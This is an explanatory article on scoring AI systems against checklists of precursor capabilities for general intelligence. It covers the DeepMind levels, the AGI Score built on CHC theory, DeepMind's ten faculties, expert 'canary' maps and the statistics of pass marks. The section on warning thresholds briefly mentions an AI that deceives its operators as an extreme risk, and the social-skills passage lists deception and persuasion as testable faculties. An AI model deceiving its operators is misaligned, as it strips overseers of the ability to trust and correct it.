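# Scoring AI systems against checklists of precursor capabilities for general intelligence

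## What a checklist score is and what it is used to claim

To give an AI system a checklist score, someone lists abilities, tests the system on each, and combines the results into a level or a percentage. A checklist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, contains abilities that people think make up such an intelligence or come before it. A precursor capability is an ability whose presence people take as a sign that general intelligence is nearer.

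Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Definitions still differ over what the AI has to do. Some require it to match human performance on cognitive tasks, others to do most economically valuable work, and others to bring about an economic result such as 10% growth in world GDP, according to *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Definitions also differ over whose performance sets the standard, from the typical adult to the expert, so one system can meet one definition and fall well short of another.

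### A made-up list of three items

Suppose a tester cares about memory and planning and writes down three abilities.

| Item | Domain | Pass mark | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a story heard yesterday | Memory | 8 of 10 | 25% | 9 of 10 | 25 |
| Recall names heard last week | Memory | 9 of 10 | 25% | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Plan a week's meals within a budget | Planning | 15 of 20 | 50% | 16 of 20 | 50 |

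Each row is an item, one ability that the tester scores separately. A domain is a group of items that count together. Here the two memory items form one domain, and meal planning has its own. The pass mark is the result at which an item counts as achieved, and the weight is the share of the total that the item can contribute. This system passes two items, which give it 25 and 50 points, for a total of 75%.

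Another tester with the same answers could give partial credit and get 0.9 × 25 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.8 × 50 = 72.5%. A third could skip the total and award a level only to systems that pass every item, in which case this system would get no level. A reader who sees only "75%" can't tell that the system forgets six names in ten.

### From single tests to percentages

Early proposals often had only one item. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues object in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that in practice the game often shows how easy people are to fool. In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and that task became the "coffee test". AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked for a robot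 that could enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, wanted machines that could do most of the work people do for pay. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents these last three tests in rising order of difficulty. Tests this hard make progress difficult to track, because every system fails until very late and the failures all look alike.

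Item-by-item grading already existed in psychology. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere took Allen Newell's criteria for a theory of the human mind and graded two theories against them: classical connectionism, which builds on neural networks, and ACT-R, which adds symbolic rules. A University at Buffalo course handout, *Anderson & Lebiere (2003) quotes* (2009), lists some of the grades. Connectionism got "Worse" for operating in real time, for example, and ACT-R got "Best".

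A fuller list for AI came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) sets out 14 areas of competency, including attention, motivation and social interaction, and seven scenarios for testing them, such as learning unfamiliar video games and Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Each task tests an area of competency in one of these scenarios. In the virtual preschool, for example, Ben moves a ball from one box to another while Sam is out of the room, and the AI has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

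Adams and colleagues ordered the scenarios by how much cognitive development they demand, but chose not to order the competencies. Rival research groups pursued the competencies in very different orders. Roboticists often began with perception and movement, and logic-minded groups with language and inference. Adams and colleagues also recognized that a long task list could encourage developers to build what they called a "big switch statement", a set of narrow programs with a selector that chooses which one to run. They thought their list of competencies was most likely neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

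Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine existing definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with two scales. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Above the lowest level, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

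| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
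| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The ratings of general systems describe the language models of 2023. To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks are not required. Morris and colleagues did not provide a benchmark, specify which tasks make up the breadth scale, or set the percentage of tasks a system must pass. They guessed that the percentage would be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities also vary across tasks.

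Their rule for refusing a level is stricter. A level is refused if testers can find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The two rules can conflict, because a system that passes 95% of the tasks still fails some that people can typically do. A tester must then decide whether those failures are too odd to matter.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It splits that ability into ten domains and gives each system a total percentage, called the AGI Score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. In March 2026 another DeepMind group, Burnell and colleagues, published a list of ten cognitive faculties and proposed scoring a system on each by the share of a human sample that it outperforms. The separate scores form a cognitive profile, with no total, and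 the paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. In their view, earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, miss some of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

### Parts, steps and signs

The significance of passing a checklist item depends on how the item relates to general intelligence. The item may be a part of general intelligence by definition. It may be a step, which has to come first whether or not it remains in the finished system, as scaffolding is a step towards a house but not a part of one. Or it may be a sign, which only tends to occur alongside general intelligence.

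Most published lists try to name the parts of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are the most explicit, since a system that solves all their tasks scores 100% and they count 100% as AGI. The competencies from Tennessee and DeepMind's faculties are also attempts to list what general intelligence contains.

Lists of steps are rarer. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a way to make one, in which experts suggest milestones and then build a graph together of how the milestones depend on one another. A milestone that underpins several others is called a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), which presented an earlier version of the method, already used the name. The graph records expert judgement, so its arrows are hypotheses about the order of milestones until events confirm them.

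In 22 of the interview transcripts for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the discussion turned to signs that would change participants' minds. Coding came up eight times, and one participant gave the example of an AI that writes 10,000 lines of code without an error. Two participants named AI companies keeping their models for internal use, which is a sign but not an ability.

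The same item can serve different purposes on different lists. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for recognising AGI, one of which is to write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. He used the task to help decide whether AGI is here, whereas in the interview such a program was a hint of what might follow. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of Marcus's tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but doubted that passing them all would show that it is.

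A part does not support a forecast on its own. A system that lacks any part has not reached the goal, but the definition doesn't fix the order in which the parts arrive or the time between them. The last part could arrive a month after the one before it, or thirty years after. Calling a capability a step is a claim that it must come before the goal. If someone can also estimate the shortest plausible delay between the two, a missing step gives an earliest date for the goal. Calling a capability a sign is a claim that the goal tends to follow it. These claims about order and frequency can inform a forecast because, unlike a definition, they can turn out to be false. Signs of AGI are hard to check because there is no undisputed past case of AGI. The nearest substitute is a record of smaller gains that came after the sign.

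People who list the components of general intelligence often also make claims about which ones are steps toward greater capability. Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest component. Morris and colleagues suspect that the ability to learn new skills would speed up progress to the next level. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks. These claims are plausible, but an item's place on a list is not evidence for them. Burnell and colleagues treat a lag in any one faculty as showing that a system lacks human generality, but they leave its effect on practical work to future experiments.

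### Distance, warnings and dates

People use a checklist's total score to estimate how far a system is from general intelligence, to claim that it has crossed a warning threshold, or to predict when general intelligence will be reached. These claims need different evidence.

Checklist scores are usually used to claim how far AI is from AGI. Burnell and Kelly (2026) introduced DeepMind's framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* with the complaint that it is hard to know how close AGI is, and Hendrycks and colleagues read their totals as a measure of the remaining gap. Reading a score of 57% as a little over halfway requires showing that the list covers the whole goal, that the tests measure the abilities they name, and that a point near the top takes about as much work as a point near the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues' list covers the whole goal by definition, but only for their own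 meaning of AGI.

The condition about work is harder to meet. Adams and colleagues quote a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that satisfies some of the requirements for AGI may not be extendable to the rest without losing what it already had. A system at 90% could therefore be impossible to improve further, and its successor might have to start from a lower score. The workshop group kept its own claims loose for similar reasons. It said that good results on 25% of the competency areas, in several scenarios, would justify claiming interesting progress, 50% very substantial progress, and 90% being almost there, but that none of this gives a rigorous percentage.

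Morris and colleagues use their levels to warn of risks. They expect job displacement around Expert AGI, and they place many of the extreme concerns, such as an AI that deceives its operators, at Exceptional and above. A warning threshold is useful only if the checklist items are relevant to the harm, the threshold is reached early enough to leave time for a response, and false alarms are rare. A total score for general ability does poorly on the first condition. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run cyber campaigns against power grids, could arrive before or after AGI, so a low AGI Score does not rule out either ability.

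The order in which a system gains abilities can matter more than its total score. Morris and colleagues worry about a system that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning, and a total score doesn't show which came first. They lean towards testing dangerous abilities directly, with items that match the safety levels in Anthropic's scaling policy, but concede that a public test could help malicious users optimise for them. They also distinguish what a system can do from how well it performs in use. They estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 was Expert in what it could produce but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best results.

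A claim about when general intelligence will arrive needs the most support. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) forecast the arrival of, roughly, an AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They list steps in software, hardware and politics, estimate the probability that each happens by 2043 given that the earlier ones have, and multiply the probabilities. Their estimates run from 16% to 95%, and the product is 0.4%. The product falls quickly as steps are added, and ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%. The calculation is sound if every step is necessary and every probability takes the earlier successes into account. If AI can reach the goal by a route that skips one of the steps, the result is too low.

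Forecasting from a total score requires a series of past scores and some reason to think the trend will continue. Hendrycks and colleagues published two scores, for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and did not extrapolate from them. That was sensible, because a straight line fits any two scores, and at least a third is needed to test whether progress is linear. Their one dated forecast, that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year, rests on a list of unsolved problems such as hallucination and continual learning. They also deny that the AGI Score directly predicts automation.

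## Choosing the criteria

Most items on AGI checklists come from psychologists' tests, wider research on the human mind, or experts' opinions about what AI still lacks. The source affects which abilities are included. For example, psychologists who study differences between people can easily overlook an ability that every adult has.

### Factor analysis and the AGI Score

Psychologists have tested mental abilities for over a century, and they sort these abilities mainly by factor analysis. They give many tests to a large group of people and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. Some tests form clusters, in which people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists assume that the tests in each cluster depend on a shared ability that can't be observed directly, called a factor. They then estimate how closely each test is related to the factor, which is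 called the test's loading.

Suppose that tests of vocabulary and general facts depend on a knowledge factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and that tests of mental rotation and mazes depend on a visual factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. The two factors correlate at 0.6. If nothing else links the tests, two tests of the same factor correlate at the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and general facts correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For tests of different factors, the correlation between the factors is multiplied in as well, so vocabulary and mental rotation correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38.

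| | General facts | Mental rotation | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| General facts | | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Mental rotation | | | 0.48 |

In practice, an analyst starts with the correlations and infers the factors from them. The two highest correlations in this table, 0.56 and 0.48, suggest two factors. The others are still well above zero, so the factors are related, and the analyst can place a more general factor above both. With hundreds of tests, the result is a hierarchy with many narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad abilities above them, and general ability at the top.

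John Carroll published a three-layer hierarchy of this kind in 1993, after surveying decades of factor-analytic studies. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had separately developed a theory that began by distinguishing fluid intelligence, used to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, built from what a person has learned. Kevin McGrew combined the two in 1997, and the result became Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. People's scores on its broad abilities correlate at roughly 0.6 on average.

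An ability can enter such a theory only if someone has written tests for it, people differ in how well they do, and those differences aren't fully explained by differences in another ability. Nearly every adult knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, so their scores on a test of this would have too little variation to correlate with anything. The theory would therefore leave this ability out, even though a machine might lack it.

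Hendrycks and colleagues built the AGI Score on CHC theory because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence and because they consider CHC the model of human intelligence with the most empirical support. They turned the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, which contain 47 separately scored abilities.

| Domain | What it covers | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | Describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council |
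| Reading and writing | letters and words, comprehension, writing, English usage | Find the missing letter in "do_r" |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | Solve a word problem about buying pens |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback, theory of mind (working out what others think) | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards |
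| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and sort them |
| Long-term memory storage | learning links between things, the gist of stories, exact wording | Summarise the end of a novel draft seen yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | List as many uses of a pencil as possible |
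| Visual processing | perception, image and video generation, visual reasoning, scanning | Find the path to the centre of a maze |
| Auditory processing | speech sounds, speech recognition, voice, rhythm, music | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme |
| Speed | reading, writing, arithmetic, searching, comparing, reacting, moving a pointer | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds |

Some of these items, such as following a user's preferences over time and speaking in a voice that doesn't sound robotic, come more from experience with chatbots than from human testing. The image and video item goes beyond the stated goal of matching a well-educated adult. One of its sample tasks is to generate a short video of somebody typing, which an adult can't do without equipment. Burnell and colleagues count native image generation among the abilities that AI systems have and people don't. A system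 could therefore match an adult in everything an adult can do and still score below 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. They acknowledge that other frameworks, such as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, treat skilled movement as a form of intelligence. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and reflect particular cultures. The choice of language directly affects the score because English usage is one of the 47 abilities. A system that worked only in Mandarin would lose those points, as would many well-educated adults in Beijing. The knowledge questions cover only some subjects, and the list omits the specialist know-how that particular jobs require.

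### Objections to CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) and Wasserman (2019) for the strengths and limits of CHC theory, and don't defend it against its critics in detail themselves. Critics in psychology argue that the theory explains little and makes no predictions that could prove it wrong. They also think it depends too much on one set of tests, the Woodcock-Johnson battery, and that independent researchers haven't consistently found the same factors. They add that no one has shown that it helps schools identify or teach children with learning disorders. Carroll himself questioned whether the merged theory was needed.

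The complaint about learning disorders hardly matters for AI, because an ability can be worth testing in a machine even if school psychologists have no use for it. The failures to replicate matter more, because if researchers with similar data keep finding different factors, the number of broad abilities is partly the analyst's choice, and so is a list of ten domains. The lack of predictions weakens the claim that a mind, like an engine, is limited by its weakest part. Factor analysis describes which scores rise and fall together across people, but that doesn't show what a mind can no longer do when one ability is missing.

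Hendrycks and colleagues support the theory by citing the century of test results behind it and the fact that, by the 2000s, almost all major intelligence tests given one-to-one had come to follow it, openly or not. The tests' adoption of the theory is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts who use tests written to fit the CHC abilities will tend to find those abilities. McGrew also co-authored the AGI Score, so its endorsement of the theory isn't independent.

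A better defence is that a checklist needs good coverage more than it needs a correct account of how abilities are related. If working memory and reasoning turned out to be a single ability, someone using the ten domains would still test all of it. They would mistakenly count it twice, which would affect the total but not the separate scores.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also start from people, but they use a wider range of evidence, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. Studies of patients can separate abilities that correlations between healthy people might not. For example, some people with amnesia can learn and keep a new skill but struggle to remember new facts. DeepMind's taxonomy therefore lists memory for skills separately from memory for facts.

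The taxonomy has eight basic faculties. Perception is taking in information, and generation is producing text, speech or actions. Attention, learning, memory and reasoning have their ordinary meanings. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks.

Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties that draw on several basic ones at once. Burnell and colleagues added them because the basic faculties overlap and build on one another, so testing each one alone wouldn't measure how well a system combines them. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

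DeepMind's taxonomy is meant to describe what a system achieves and leave open how it does so. It therefore doesn't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, which are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not share. It does include working memory, but as an executive function, because working memory combines memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. The AGI Score, by contrast, has separate domains for working memory, long-term storage and retrieval.

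The domains of the AGI Score correspond only loosely to DeepMind's faculties.

| AGI Score domain | Nearest place in DeepMind's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | memory for facts |
| Reading and writing | perception and generation |
| Mathematics | reasoning and problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | reasoning, problem solving, executive functions and social cognition |
| Working memory | executive functions |
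| Long-term memory storage | learning and memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | memory, with idea generation under executive functions |
| Visual processing | perception and problem solving, with no place for making images |
| Auditory processing | perception and speech generation |
| Speed | none |

Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a full domain. Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty because, they argue, it depends partly on hardware and the network. They would still time a system on every task, since a driverless car has to recognise a hazard in time to react. Their approach seems better, because a company could raise a system's speed score by buying faster chips, without changing its knowledge or reasoning.

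The AGI Score has no domain for metacognition. The closest item tests for hallucination, the production of made-up facts. A tester asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign. A test of metacognition would also check, for instance, whether the answers a system gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

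Attention has no domain of its own in the AGI Score either, although it appears in the definitions of reasoning and working memory. Burnell and colleagues divide attention into how much a system can focus on at once, how well it stays on a task and ignores distractions, and whether it notices an unexpected change. For example, an AI agent reconciling invoices should ignore routine pop-ups but stop when the bank reports a stolen card.

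Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains of the AGI Score, placing empathy under common sense, the reading of facial expressions under image captioning, and theory of mind under reasoning. They have no items for cooperation, negotiation, persuasion or deception, all of which are in DeepMind's taxonomy. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could count as harmful. If a developer deliberately built a system that couldn't deceive anyone, it would score lower on social skills, even though most people would welcome that limitation.

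DeepMind's taxonomy also includes control of a body or a robot, but mentions touch, smell and the sense of temperature only as possible additions. It omits creativity because people disagree about what makes an idea good, and because its components, such as knowledge and flexible thinking, already appear elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues also left out values and willingness to take risks, which affect what a system tends to do, because they wanted to list what it can do.

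A list drawn from theory can include capabilities that existing tests don't measure well. When DeepMind released the taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. A list based on existing AI tests might have left out most of these faculties.

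### Experts' milestones and the causal map

Cremer and Whittlestone start from a future event and work back to the abilities that might lead to it. They expect some abilities to make others possible because this has happened before. For example, a better method for training neural networks with many layers arguably led to rapid progress in recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text.

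Cremer and Whittlestone's method begins with choosing an event and experts who know something relevant to it. If the event is AI that can manipulate elections, the right experts include people who run online influence campaigns, since they know what still holds them back. For human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone want psychologists, philosophers and experts on animal minds as well as computer scientists.

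The interviewer asks experts what current AI systems can't do, rather than asking for milestones directly. Few people are experts on how to reach human-level AI, but a machine learning researcher knows the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist can name human abilities that he doesn't see in machines. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone. For example, "These systems forget what they learned last week" becomes "can learn continually". The organisers can also survey a larger group to check which milestones other experts accept.

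Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can agree on a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A, and the difference matters when someone later checks the map against events. They can each draw a map and then combine them, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

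The canaries are milestones on the finished map that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks, meaning that an important later milestone can't be reached without them. The experts have to decide how many arrows count as many. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low threshold, arguing that missing an important milestone is worse than watching a few irrelevant ones.

They tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from 34 limitations of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, that 25 experts had named in Cremer's earlier interviews. The two authors drew the arrows themselves and picked three canaries. The first is the ability to form abstract representations and attach symbols to them. The second, which they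 call positing unobservables, is the ability to use ideas that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. The third is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, update and use in new situations.

In their detailed example, flexible memory has one incoming arrow and five outgoing ones.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Compact representations | Flexible memory | Raw input is too bulky to store without compression |
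| Flexible memory | Reinterpreting old data | The system has to retrieve what it stored and change it |
| Flexible memory | Learning from changing data | Stored knowledge has to change as new data arrives |
| Flexible memory | Continual learning | The same reason applies over a longer period |
| Flexible memory | Acting where rewards are rare and late | The system has to remember what it did long before the reward |
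| Flexible memory | Reasoning by analogy | The system has to recall an earlier case to compare it with a new one |

The reasons are plausible but untested, and Cremer and Whittlestone call their map far from definitive and want more experts to check it.

The AGI Score results for GPT-5 allow a rough check of the map. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage. These results seem consistent with the map, where the arrows into grammar and mathematical reasoning come from abstract representations, so these abilities could appear before flexible memory. But GPT-5 could also use a lot of information in its prompt, which some people might call flexible memory. If it had done well at continual learning, a defender of the map could have said that its long prompts provided the flexible memory it needed. The map makers would need to attach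 a test to each milestone before the results come in, so that nobody can adjust the definitions afterwards.

Asking about limitations also leaves out whatever machines already do well. The 34 milestones include nothing on recognising speech, for instance, presumably because deep learning was already good at it. The method can produce items that aren't abilities of the system, too. One milestone is that humans can interpret what happens inside a neural network, which depends as much on the researchers as on the network. Several others overlap, and Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that later research will have to show which are separate.

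They also worry that a good map of milestones could serve as a research plan and speed up the progress it was meant to warn of. Another worry is that some abilities might enable others almost at once, leaving too little delay before the later milestones for a canary to give useful warning.

### Necessary items and other routes

Few published items have been seriously tested to see whether general intelligence requires them. One test is whether people who lack an ability are still generally intelligent. An adult who was born deaf can't judge which of two notes is higher, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence, but she would lose most of the AGI Score's points for auditory processing. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each extra one probably helps. The AGI Score makes no such allowance. Hendrycks and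 colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, a higher standard than a college degree.

Another way to test a proposed precursor is to check whether a machine has acquired the later ability without it. Children learn letters before they write essays, but GPT-4 got no credit for recognising letters in the AGI Score and full credit for writing. Language models take in text as tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of them, so a model can learn to write good paragraphs while still struggling to spell. For GPT-4, recognising letters wasn't a step towards writing. It may still be worth testing, because a person who writes well can also spell, but its absence was a poor indicator of how well GPT-4 wrote.

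Memory is a harder case because developers can work around its weaknesses. They make up for a lack of long-term memory by putting a whole project into the prompt, and for unreliable recall by letting a system search for documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts take a lot of computation, can overload a system, and fail when a job builds on days or weeks of experience. Search, they argue, still leaves the system without a growing store of its own experience. They think people who mistake these workarounds for real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

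Their argument about long prompts depends on facts that could change. Suppose a system keeps written notes, searches them well, and runs an office for three months as reliably as a person with a good memory. It would pass the item "can do work that depends on last month's events" but fail "can store experience without external notes". The list maker would then have to explain why the failure matters when the work gets done. One possible reason is that notes capture facts better than they capture skill or judgement. A tester could check this by giving the system a job that takes weeks of practice to learn.

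Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal the parts and may be unable to separate them. They acknowledge that when a system looks up historical events online, it shows that it can search, not that it remembers history. At a minimum, they want the people the system is compared with to have the same tools.

### Whether humans are the right template

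The wider objection is that human abilities may be the wrong template for a machine. Human minds developed under limits that a machine may not share. Burnell and colleagues write that attention is especially important when a system has limited cognitive resources, and that forgetting helps it store information efficiently. A machine with far more capacity might need less of both. It might also have useful abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, which a checklist based on human abilities would leave out. Finally, abilities that tend to go together in people, such as reasoning and memory, may not go together in AI systems, so this has to be tested separately.

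Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and they expect systems to develop abilities that don't fit their taxonomy. They reply that the taxonomy is a starting point for others to revise, and that it describes results rather than mechanisms, so a machine can earn credit for reaching a result in an unfamiliar way. The second reply covers only part of the objection, because a machine can still lose credit for failing to produce a result it doesn't need.

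Anyone who defines AGI as matching human abilities has a stronger reply. On that definition, a human-based list is the right one, just as a list of what chefs can do is right for deciding whether a machine matches a chef. But the conclusion is then narrower, because a low score shows only that the machine differs from a person, and we would need further evidence to conclude that it is weak.

### Vetting a proposed item

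Suppose someone proposes to add this item to a checklist: the system can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right.

1. Is the item a part of general intelligence, a step towards it, or a sign of it? This one could be a part, since people judge their own certainty all the time. To call it a step, the proposer would have to name an ability that can't come without it, and describe a result that would prove the claim wrong.

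2. Can the people who set the standard do it? They can, but many are overconfident. The comparison should be with how well people actually estimate, not with perfect estimates.

3. Would a person who lacked it still count as generally intelligent? An overconfident surgeon does. That makes it hard to justify refusing the label AGI to a system over this item alone.

4. Does it matter how the system gets the result? A system could answer each question ten times and report how often the answers agreed. It would pass if the proposer wants reliable estimates, and perhaps fail if the proposer wants self-knowledge. The proposer should decide which before anyone runs the test.

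5. Does another item already cover it? A system that makes up a fact and is sure of it would fail both this item and one on hallucination. If both stay on the list, they should probably share a domain, so that one weakness doesn't count fully twice.

6. Does the result depend mainly on the system? Here it does. Response time is a doubtful case, because it also depends on the hardware and the network.

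7. Can anyone test it now? A tester can collect the answers to which the system gave 80% and count how many were right. Nobody has an agreed test for "conscious perception", one of the 34 milestones from Cremer's interviews, so a tester couldn't score it even if every expert thought it essential.

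## Setting the tests and pass marks

Once an ability is on a checklist, someone has to choose a test for it and decide what result counts as a pass. For many items in the AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ability, give sample questions, and name an existing test with a pass mark.

Common sense is worth 2 of the 100 points. To earn them, a system must score above 85% on PIQA, a test about how physical objects behave in everyday situations, and above 80% on the commonsense morality questions in the ETHICS test. The tester turns off search and gives no points for passing only one test.

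The rule for science is more lenient. A system gets 1 point if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full 2 points if it is proficient in at least two. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted to test for a reasonable knowledge of science rather than knowledge of every subject. To show proficiency, a system needs a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high school students take for college credit. A 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher.

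Visual perception has five tasks, such as recognising objects and spotting what is wrong in a video. Proficiency in one task earns 2 points and proficiency in all five earns 4, but proficiency in two, three or four earns no more than proficiency in one. GPT-5 got 2 points, so it could have been proficient in anywhere from one to four tasks.

| Item | Points | Test and pass mark | Role of the test |
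|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 | Above 85% on PIQA and above 80% on ETHICS commonsense morality | Necessary |
| Reading long documents | 1 | Above 55% on LongBench v2, with a hallucination rate below 1% on a separate test | Suggests proficiency |
| Writing | 3 | At least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an exam for graduate school | Sufficient, after checks |
| Arithmetic | 2 | Above 95% on GSM8K, a set of word problems | Sufficient, after checks |
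| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, the human level | Sufficient, after checks |
| Planning | 1 | At least 90% on each of two planning tests | Necessary |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Above 80% on each of five tests | Necessary |
| Transcribing clear speech | 2 | Fewer than 5.83% of words wrong, the human level | Necessary |
| Natural-sounding speech | 2 | No named test | The tester listens and decides |

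A necessary test can only rule a system out, just as an eyesight test can only rule out an applicant for a driving licence. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat test sets as necessary but not sufficient, because no set of questions covers everything an ability involves. If a system passed both common sense tests but failed the sample question that asks what people do when they board a plane, the tester would have a reason to withhold the points.

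They do call several tests sufficient, as long as the system hasn't memorised the answers and still does well when the questions change slightly. They explain some of the pass marks, such as those set at human level, but give no reason for 85% on PIQA or 55% on LongBench v2.

### Progress below the pass mark

To get the point for reading paragraphs, a system must pass three tests. One is CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, on which the system must score above 85%.

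| Version | CoQA result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 0 |
| Second | 84% | 0 |
| Third | 86% | 1 |

The second version gets no credit for being far better than the first, yet the third gets full credit for the item despite being barely better than the second. Any improvement between 86% and 100% would also leave the score unchanged.

The difference between the last two versions could easily be luck. On a 400-question test with a pass mark of above 85%, a system with a long-run accuracy of 84% has about a 27% chance of passing, and one with a long-run accuracy of 86% has about a 31% chance of failing. The problem gets worse when an item has several tests. A system exactly at the pass mark on all five visual reasoning tests would pass each one about half the time, but all five only about 3% of the time if the results were independent.

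Using more questions and running the test several times make a score more reliable. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same AI system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. They want testers to report the uncertainty in each estimate, including uncertainty about whether the test measures the right ability.

A tester should also publish the raw results. Hendrycks and colleagues' tables list the points that GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned, but not the test results behind them. For example, GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction, which is measured with pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices. Two points are for puzzles described in words and two are for puzzles shown as pictures. In each format, a system gets 1 point for reaching the 50th percentile of people and 2 for reaching the 90th. GPT-5 could have reached the 90th percentile in one format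 and fallen below the 50th in the other, or scored between the 50th and 90th in both.

Pass marks like these are related to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in smaller language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. For example, if a model has to produce a five-digit answer and its errors on the digits are independent, steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count.

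| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

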